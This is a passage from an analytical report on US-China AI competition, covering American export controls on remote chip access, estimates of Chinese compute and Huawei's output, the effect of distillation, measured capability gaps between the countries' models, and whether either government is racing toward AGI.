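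The immediate reason for a new rule was the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. American authorities opened their investigation in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

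Officials disagreed about what to do next. According to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State, Defense and the trade representative's office had for months wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List, but that the decision belonged to Commerce. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the list later in November.

BIS released the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. Linked data centres that share work count as one. The restricted countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became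 A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 in all.

Reports convert the threshold into different numbers of chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) puts it at roughly 750 H100s, which fits the H100's TPP of 15,800. VOA's figure of about 330 advanced Nvidia chips probably refers to the newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. Either way, the threshold is low for a company that trains frontier models. Training the imaginary 100-billion-parameter model from the start of this report, which could be done in 17 days on 10,000 H100s, would take nearly eight months on 750.

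The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up with prohibited users. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. So Microsoft can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor would need one. A separate exemption from the data-centre rule covers computing used only to run recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

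If a data centre cannot or will not tell a chip supplier enough about who uses the centre's computers, BIS now presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. The rule also applies to chips already installed, because BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a new transfer. VOA (2026) reported that, in guidance of 1 December, BIS told some operators already serving restricted customers that they must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS will decide each request case by case.

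It is uncertain whether BIS has the power to do all this. It had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit authority over cloud services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the legal basis for parts of the rule is unclear. BIS now says that the 2023 rules already barred some of these arrangements, including those in which a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has invited companies to report their own past violations. A data centre operator that wanted to challenge the rule in court would have to weigh the risk of being accused of past violations.

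### First effects on Zhipu and Moonshot

The earliest evidence of what the rule may do comes from two Chinese developers, through people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. The Business Times carried the report.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. The new rule could delay the release further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

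Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, a schedule that would put the next, Kimi K4, around January 2027. One source now expects it around mid-2027. The company believes that the gap between releases could grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and that capacity inside China could not make up the loss. It may keep some overseas access, since it has been trying to rent more compute in Europe and some of its existing providers may get licences.

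Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects blocking distillation to mostly hurt the refinement of existing models, and the loss of remote compute to hurt the long initial training runs behind flagship releases. If he is right, most of the rule's effect will not be visible until well into 2027.

### China's leverage

China has its own choke point because it refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for motors, weapons and precision machinery. Its controls on exporting them have already won concessions on chips. In July 2025, Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 as part of wider negotiations in which, according to the White House, China agreed to cooperate on rare earths. Mint's *Nvidia’s Huang Wins China Reprieve in Rare Trade War Reversal* quotes Tobin Marcus, an analyst at Wolfe Research, as saying that senior officials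 were describing the H20 decision as an explicit trade.

A second exchange followed that autumn. On 29 September BIS issued its "Affiliates Rule", which would have extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a company on the list. On 9 October China announced much broader rare-earth controls. Like the American foreign direct product rule, these would have reached some goods made abroad, in this case goods made with small amounts of Chinese material. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, each government suspended its new measure (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, 2025). The United States has since extended its suspension beyond the original end date of November 2026.

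The United States has added controls despite this leverage. China's foreign ministry said the remote-access rule broke understandings between the two countries, and it promised "necessary measures" in response.

Beijing has also turned down chips that the United States was willing to let it buy. In August 2025, weeks after the United States cleared the H20 for sale, Chinese officials warned AI companies against buying it, citing security and quality concerns, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). China eventually refused the chip, according to Patria.cz's *Vítězství pro Nvidii*. By May 2026, about ten companies had American clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any. This may be partly because Beijing discouraged purchases, although Nvidia also points to strict American conditions and limited volumes.

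This looks self-defeating for a country short of computing power, but it makes more sense if the government's priority is to guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which need large orders to improve. It is also directly relevant to whether American controls backfire.

### Whether controls backfire

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that controls help Huawei win the Chinese market. If Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia chips, they write their software for Huawei's, and Huawei can spend the extra revenue on better products and eventually compete abroad. Selling to China, he says, would keep its developers dependent on American technology. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a similar case for an American "tech stack", a package of hardware and software that other countries would build on. Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China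 Licenses* (2025) reported that Trump also defended the H200 decision by saying it would reduce demand for Chinese chips.

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, replied that the decision gave away America's greatest advantage over China in AI. The day before the announcement, the Institute for Progress had estimated that H200 exports could cut the American lead in AI compute from about tenfold to fivefold at most. Tim Fist, a director there, thought China would combine Nvidia chips with Chinese cloud services and models, which would leave only the chips, the bottom layer of the stack, American.

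Another weakness of the demand argument is that it assumes Chinese chipmakers are short of customers, when most of the evidence suggests they are short of machines and memory. A factory that already sells every good chip it makes would lose little business to Nvidia. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, said in December 2025 that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip that relied on illegally procured foreign supplies. Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports his prediction that Huawei's next chip would be a step backwards once the company had to rely on Chinese factories.

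Those who think the controls have failed usually point to the quality of Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (2025), an opinion article, cites Zhipu's GLM-4.5, a competitive model released six months after the company went on the Entity List and able to run on eight H20s. GLM-4.5 is evidence of skilful engineering under restrictions, but weak evidence of self-reliance, because the H20 is an Nvidia chip. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025, with official encouragement, it failed and had to delay the release.

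Models can also score well on tests when the data centres that run them are short of chips, so a ranking by test scores would miss the shortage. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, users complained that it was extremely slow. Mint's article on China's struggle to run its models reported usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese developers. It suggested that the shortage helps explain why these developers publish their models' parameters, since companies with more chips can then serve the users.

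Chinese officials and analysts describe the effects of the controls differently. The Commerce Ministry said that the remote-access rule interfered with normal trade and disrupted global supply chains. The analysts whom Tao interviewed mostly accepted that controls would partly constrain access to advanced computing, and Xiang thought that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". The analysts also expected the controls to speed up the move to domestic chips, especially for running models, where Huawei and Cambricon processors can already do much of what the H200 does. Xiang argued that China could match or beat the United States in making practical AI cheap enough for wide use. His argument is close to Ding's view that spreading a technology matters more than leading in it, but it appeared in a state newspaper, which has an interest in publishing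 hopeful forecasts.

Controls can slow China now and still make it more self-reliant later. Chan expects them to widen the gap with American models in the near term and to make Chinese industry harder to cut off over time. The disagreement is about how much of that self-reliance the controls cause. Beijing was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022, and it told companies to avoid the H20 when they were free to buy it, so much of the push for self-reliance would probably have happened anyway. This is less true of private companies. Moonshot rented Nvidia chips abroad for as long as it could and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers only now that this supply is at risk.

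How fast Chinese chips improve matters more than either side's theory of dependence. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year because Zhipu, DeepSeek and others are working with Huawei on systems that must run reliably through months of training. Chan's benchmark is how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips.

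## How much compute each country has, and how much capability it buys

In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) examined 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90 per cent of them on Western hardware. China's total compute is harder to establish. Published figures for its share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to about 15 per cent, mostly because analysts count different things.

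### Counting by location, owner and destination

The 15 per cent figure is China's share of known AI clusters, counted by the country where they are located. Researchers can count a cluster only if someone has announced, photographed or reported it, and Chinese companies have had good reason not to disclose theirs since the export controls began. A cluster in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese company uses all of it.

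Counting by owner gives a much lower figure. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of global compute. By its count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent at the end of 2025, though it warns that its ownership data do not capture every chip. The missing chips probably include smuggled ones, which their owners want to hide. Chips that a Chinese company rents from Oracle count as Oracle's.

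A newer count uses customs records and data on domestic production to track where chips go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72 per cent in the United States. This is probably the best guide to how much compute is in China, because customs records include chips that nobody has announced. It excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

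Other analysts estimate all the compute Chinese developers can use, wherever it is. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up the chips that China has bought, smuggled, made and rented. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The next day, another ChinaTalk writer estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need and also got about 2.8 million. The second writer admits that the method involved a lot of guesswork, so the match may be luck.

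Later in 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), the Washington think tank that had estimated the effect of H200 exports, put the total at 4.6 million. IFP expected it to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study.

### What Huawei can make

A country's stock of chips reflects what it could buy in past years. If foreign supply shrinks, China's future stock will depend more on its own factories, and above all on Huawei.

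Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so Huawei's would provide less than 4 per cent as much compute (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million). Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, that figure would reach only 6 per cent. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is about five times IFP's figure for all the compute China has.

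Other estimates are similar or lower. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, deliberately assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, more than most forecasters expected, and still put Huawei's computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027. IFP compared Huawei with all American production, including Nvidia's American competitors, and got 1 to 2 per cent, a figure the Hudson Institute cites. All these groups depend on much the same public roadmaps and leaks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

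Huawei's main constraint in 2026 is memory. Epoch worked out its 2026 total by asking where the memory for each chip would come from:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
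| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about 16 per cent of the chips have HBM made in China, and half have no HBM. When a model answers a question, it first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data fetched from memory. It then writes the reply one token at a time, fetching its parameters again for each token. Huawei works around its shortage of HBM by selling the 950PR for the reading stage, where slow memory does less harm, and saving its HBM for the 950DT.

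Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out during 2026. CXMT has started making HBM3, which South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but manufacturing problems leave only a fifth of its output usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Chinese memory production should still grow quickly, and Epoch expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times to 11 times by 2028. But by then Nvidia should also get about nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory, up from nearly three times in 2026. Multiplied together, these ratios give Nvidia a lead of roughly 100 times, so Epoch thinks Huawei could be making about 1 per cent of Nvidia's compute in 2028 if it has only Chinese memory. If Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply, it would reach 11 per cent.

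After that, the chips themselves become the bigger problem. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei plans to make up for this by stacking layers of circuitry, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to do the same. Huawei does better at connecting chips. One of its systems links 384 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. This helps each customer get more out of weak chips but doesn't increase the number of chips available.

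### Where the rest of China's compute comes from

Since Huawei makes so little, most of China's compute has to come from elsewhere. IFP estimates that Chinese companies rent nearly a quarter of their supply in foreign data centres and that smuggled chips provide a further fifth. The rest comes from domestic chips and legal imports. Some of the legal imports are Nvidia graphics cards of the kind people use for games and design. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says Chinese firms bought more than a million of these cards this year because they fall just under the limits in the export rules.

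Smuggled chips are the hardest part of China's compute to estimate, since successful smugglers leave few records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds that indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch treats this as close to a minimum and, allowing for undetected smuggling, estimates a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. The median would have been about a third of China's compute at the time. Trade statistics provide a rough check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers this gap consistent with smuggling.

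Analysts estimate rented compute by looking for large data centres abroad and trying to work out who the tenants are. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, account for about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The company that runs two of them gets 69 per cent of its revenue from an unnamed firm with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. More direct evidence comes from 2025, when four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

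These shares can change a lot even if the number of rented chips stays the same. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that more than a third of China's compute was rented. In November, using a new model, it estimated about a fifth. A third of 2.8 million is a little under a million H100-equivalents, and the November figure for rented compute is roughly 1.2 million, so the amount rented had, if anything, gone up. The share fell because the estimate of China's total compute rose to about 6 million, as implied by the November figures. That is well above IFP's 4.6 million, which suggests how uncertain all these numbers are.

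Rented chips are more useful to leading developers than their one-fifth share suggests, because they tend to sit in large clusters, and training a frontier model requires thousands of chips working closely together. The rented share rises to a third when ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. The American licensing rule of November 2026 now threatens this rented compute.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that national totals are the wrong measure. It says China can have fewer chips than the United States and still match the biggest American training runs, if it can gather enough of them in one laboratory. CSIS put those runs at roughly 100,000 chips and thought China had enough.

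The argument is right about a single training run, but developers also need chips to test ideas beforehand and serve customers afterwards. A government that gave all its chips to one laboratory would deprive the others. The scale needed to compete has also grown. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

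### From chips to months

Compute matters to the question of who is ahead mainly because it makes AI more capable. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. ChinaTalk, which relays the calculation, says this advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.

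The conversion relies on the fact that the compute behind the best models keeps growing. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute today has about what the leader had at some earlier date, and the lead is the time since then. Let R be the ratio between the leader's compute and the follower's, and let g be the factor by which effective compute grows in a year. Effective compute is raw computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a discovery that halves the operations needed for a given result doubles it. The lead is the number of months that growth takes to multiply effective compute by R:

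g^(months / 12) = R

months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Putting in a ratio of 16 and a lead of 13 months gives a g of about 13.

A thirteenfold increase every year is roughly what other evidence would suggest. Sastry and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the training compute of notable models doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year. Better methods would then have to provide a further factor of a little over 3, which is close to common estimates.

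IFP does not seem to have used this formula, however. ChinaTalk says that IFP based its figure on how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a secondary summary, says that IFP analysed the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. IFP therefore probably estimated how many index points 16 times the compute would add, and then how long the leading models had taken to gain that many points. If so, IFP did not need to assume a growth rate, and 13 is just the value of g that produces the same answer.

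The choice of g matters a great deal:

| Compute ratio R | Lead if g = 4 | Lead if g = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 months | 6.5 months |
| 7 (chips by country, 72% against 10%) | 17 months | 9 months |
| 16 (leading laboratories) | 24 months | 13 months |

Using 13 assumes that Chinese laboratories know every method the Americans know and lack only the chips. Using 4, the growth in raw compute alone, assumes that their methods are as far behind as their compute. The right number is presumably in between, because researchers publish a lot and change jobs, but leading American developers keep some methods secret.

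Other writers have converted compute into lead time quite differently. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years. That implies a g between about 3 and 10, and would turn IFP's ratio of 16 into a lead of 14 to 29 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected a lead of only three to six months from a ratio of five, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. The formula gives seven and a half months for the same ratio if g is 13.

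Some analysts measure delay in compute and others in capability, so their estimates are easy to confuse. ChinaTalk says the new rule on rented chips will make Chinese firms reach a given amount of compute six months later than they otherwise would. IFP forecasts that China's compute will roughly double in a year, so losing a third of it would set the country back about seven months by that measure. But if effective compute at the frontier grows 13-fold a year (g = 13), the same loss would add only about two months to the capability gap. Most of that growth doesn't come from the size of China's chip stock, and Chinese laboratories would still benefit from better methods.

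### What distillation is worth

A gap of 13 months is about twice what most people measure. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on a better model's replies. CNAS (2026) notes that the technique itself is legitimate, since developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

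Distillation saves compute because another developer has already done the compute-intensive part of the training. American developers now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In this kind of training, the model tries a hard problem repeatedly and learns little from most attempts. A developer that trains on the finished model's answers gets the successful attempts without using compute on the failed ones. In one study, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

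IFP used experiments of this kind, mainly those DeepSeek published with R1, to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The comparison follows from the formula and is not separate evidence. Halving the months reduces the ratio to its square root, whatever g is, so the ratio falls from 16 to 4, as it would if Chinese companies had four times as many chips.

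Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington also thinks that the gap could almost double without distillation. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models being copied and wants the copying stopped, says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more doubtful. It examines what Anthropic said three Chinese developers had used Claude for, and judges the likely impact to be very mixed. A lot of distillation is routine work, such as cleaning up existing data, that several models could do. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Moonshot denies distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture.

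The scale of the copying is better documented than its effect. Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Nobody outside those firms knows how much worse their models would be without the messages, and an experiment on a small model provides little evidence about a frontier one.

Chinese laboratories may also gain from being behind in ways other than copying answers. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind others. A company that waits a few months can buy the same specialised training data for a fraction of the price, and it learns from its rivals' products which ideas are worth trying. If these savings are large, IFP's figure of 6.5 months understates the total China gains from American progress.

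ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he did so because distillation reproduces what Claude can already do, so it can keep closing the gap but can hardly put ByteDance ahead. American developers have also strengthened their safeguards against distillation. Anthropic reports that the amount of data taken from its models has fallen steeply, but it expects people to find ways around the new measures.

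### The measured gap

Analysts who measure the gap directly usually ask how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Epoch put the gap between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months.

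These results fit IFP's calculation, which subtracts 6.5 months for distillation from a compute advantage of 13 months to get a gap of 6.5 months. But the effect of distillation is so uncertain that it would not be hard to get a result that matches the known gap, so the fit is only mild support for either input.

On other measures, the two countries look much closer, or further apart. According to Heffernan's summary, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found a difference of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies without knowing which models wrote them. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

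The percentage is close to meaningless because Arena's points work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two scores matters. If the website added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent even though no model had changed. A difference of 39 points means that people should prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That is a modest advantage, and it mostly reflects ordinary questions, many of which both models answer well. Being much better at long programming tasks or difficult mathematics does little to win votes from people who ask for a holiday itinerary.

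Models' scores differ more on harder tests. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many of these tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late November 2026 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of the gap is due to a recent change in the index, which added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

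Earlier in the year, The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported the opposite trend. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research company, put the gap at 6 per cent, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, after Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a ranking for programming tasks that models carry out on their own. These percentages and the index scores can be converted into months only if one knows when an American model first got the same result on the same version of the test.

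Estimates of the lag in months also differ, partly because they cover different skills and models. In a study that NDTV reported, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models (those anyone can download) were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It tested them only on cyber tasks. Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, but it compared open models with closed ones, not one country with another.

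The timing of model releases adds noise to estimates of the gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that developers release models every few weeks or months, so progress comes in jumps. The gap looks widest just before a major Chinese release and narrowest just after it. These studies measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, which scaling01 distinguishes from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. That second figure is a forecast, and it could be much longer if China loses access to chips.

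All these studies also date a model from its public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, which would make it about nine months.

### Can efficiency make up for scarce chips?

Many people instead conclude from the small gap that Chinese engineers have learned to manage with fewer chips. DeepSeek claimed that it spent $6 million training the model that alarmed investors in January 2025, when American companies were spending tens of millions. AI Under Heaven criticizes Chinese imitation but says that Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on making models more efficient. *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), connects this emphasis on efficiency to the export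 controls and to Chinese developers' tighter access to finance.

In the formula, if both countries adopt a method that doubles what a chip can do, R stays at 16 and the gap does not change. If only Chinese laboratories have the method, R falls to 8 and they gain a little over three months. To make up 6.5 months, they would need methods four times as efficient as the Americans' and would have to keep them secret.

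In reply to the efficiency argument, Epoch AI says that efficiency closes the gap only if it helps laboratories with little compute more than those with a lot. Epoch's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect those with less compute to find better methods faster. Researchers find such methods by running experiments, which also take compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch adds that Chinese laboratories publish many of their best ideas, so American ones can adopt them within months.

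Efficiency could favour China in one way. A laboratory with slow memory or slow connections between chips has to solve problems that its richer rivals can avoid by buying better hardware. DeepSeek's best-known invention, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs while it handles long texts, which helps every laboratory but especially those short of memory. This might justify a somewhat smaller R for running models, but a fourfold advantage in training them is harder to believe.

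Distillation and efficiency are hard to tell apart because both produce a Chinese model that is better than its developer's compute would predict. The next year may help to separate them. If distillation accounts for half of the 13 months and the new safeguards work, the gap should widen by several months during 2027, well beyond the two months that losing all rented compute would add on its own. If Chinese laboratories have mostly been relying on better methods, the gap should widen much less. Tom's Hardware mentions an estimate of nine months for the gap if distillation becomes harder, but no one has yet measured a gap that large under the new conditions.

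## Whether the United States and China are running the same race

Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models in months assumes that both countries are pursuing the same goal. Their competition is a race only if four conditions hold: both sides want the same thing, there is a point at which one of them has won, coming first brings far greater benefits than coming second, and each side speeds up or slows down because of the other. The evidence is much better for some of these conditions than for others, and it often differs between governments and companies.

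### What the American government wants

American officials have meant at least two things by winning the AI race. Under President Biden, winning meant building AGI first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, the idea spread in Washington that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate the rest permanently. Axios reported in January 2025, after private conversations with Biden's senior officials, that they judged every move by whether it would keep China from building AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs.

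President Trump still says that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but some of his advisers have doubted that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks took winning to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* notes that Sacks cited the need to win as a reason to sell advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Biden's diffusion rule, which was also meant to keep the United States ahead of China, would have capped such sales.

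China clearly shares the goal as Sacks defines it, because it also wants other countries to build on its technology. It is much harder to show that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first.

### What the Chinese state says it wants

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser when the first chip controls took effect, has since written that American policy was based for decades on the assumption that China was running the same race a few steps behind. At least in AI, Beijing's published plans set a different goal.

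China's main AI policy is the State Council of China's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. The aim is to get AI into almost every industry and public service. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) gives the targets as a "penetration rate" of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030 for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). China could meet both targets with models a year behind the best. As Transformer points out, the policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

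The Chinese government's *15th Five-Year Plan*, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, mentions AGI. In a section on algorithms, the government promises to encourage agents, robots and several other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter from AI Safety in China, examined all 30 mentions of AI in the plan and reports that no major national policy document had used the term since a Politburo study session touched on it in 2023. The wording doesn't commit the government to a date or a particular method, and the Chinese term can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI".

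The government makes a second, easily missed reference in a box on brain science, where it says it will "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This research project is listed alongside better treatments for heart disease and a deep-sea station, so it hardly looks like the centre of a national effort.

Some of the plan's language sounds more urgent in news reports than in context. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) opens with a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid for leadership in AI, quantum technology and other fields. In the English translation of the plan, "unconventional measures" apply to industrial weak points: chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI comes in the next section, on frontier science, where the government makes no such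 promise. The government's urgency seems to be mostly about technologies whose supply foreigners can cut off. These include chips, so the push will also help Chinese AI developers.

Transformer argues that a serious state programme to build AGI would have to bring the country's compute together, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. The Five-Year Plan slightly weakens the second claim, because in it the government promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters" and a national system to monitor and schedule computing power. The stated aims are to match supply with demand and make computing cheaper for small companies, but officials could also use such a system to reserve the nation's chips for one laboratory.

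Public documents cannot rule out a secret programme. The United States did not announce the Manhattan Project. Rendall and his co-authors claim only that China does not appear to be racing in public. But a project large enough to compete with the leading American laboratories would use so much of China's limited compute that Chinese companies would probably notice the shortage.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, draws the strongest conclusion from this kind of evidence. His 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Many of these actors stand to gain from the story. According to a New Yorker account relayed by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials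 in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The writers who reject the idea of an AI race are less independent of one another than they look. Transformer's article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and his co-authors cite them both. Their reading of Chinese state policy is still consistent with the text of the Five-Year Plan, but it describes Chinese companies less accurately.

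### What Chinese companies say they want

Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, writes that Chinese developers talk about AGI less than American ones do, with exceptions such as Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive. Transformer also names the head of Zhipu as an exception. These exceptions are important because the three companies make several of China's best models. Liang has named AGI as DeepSeek's goal since 2023. In September 2025, Wu told Alibaba's annual cloud conference that AGI would be only the beginning, and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself.

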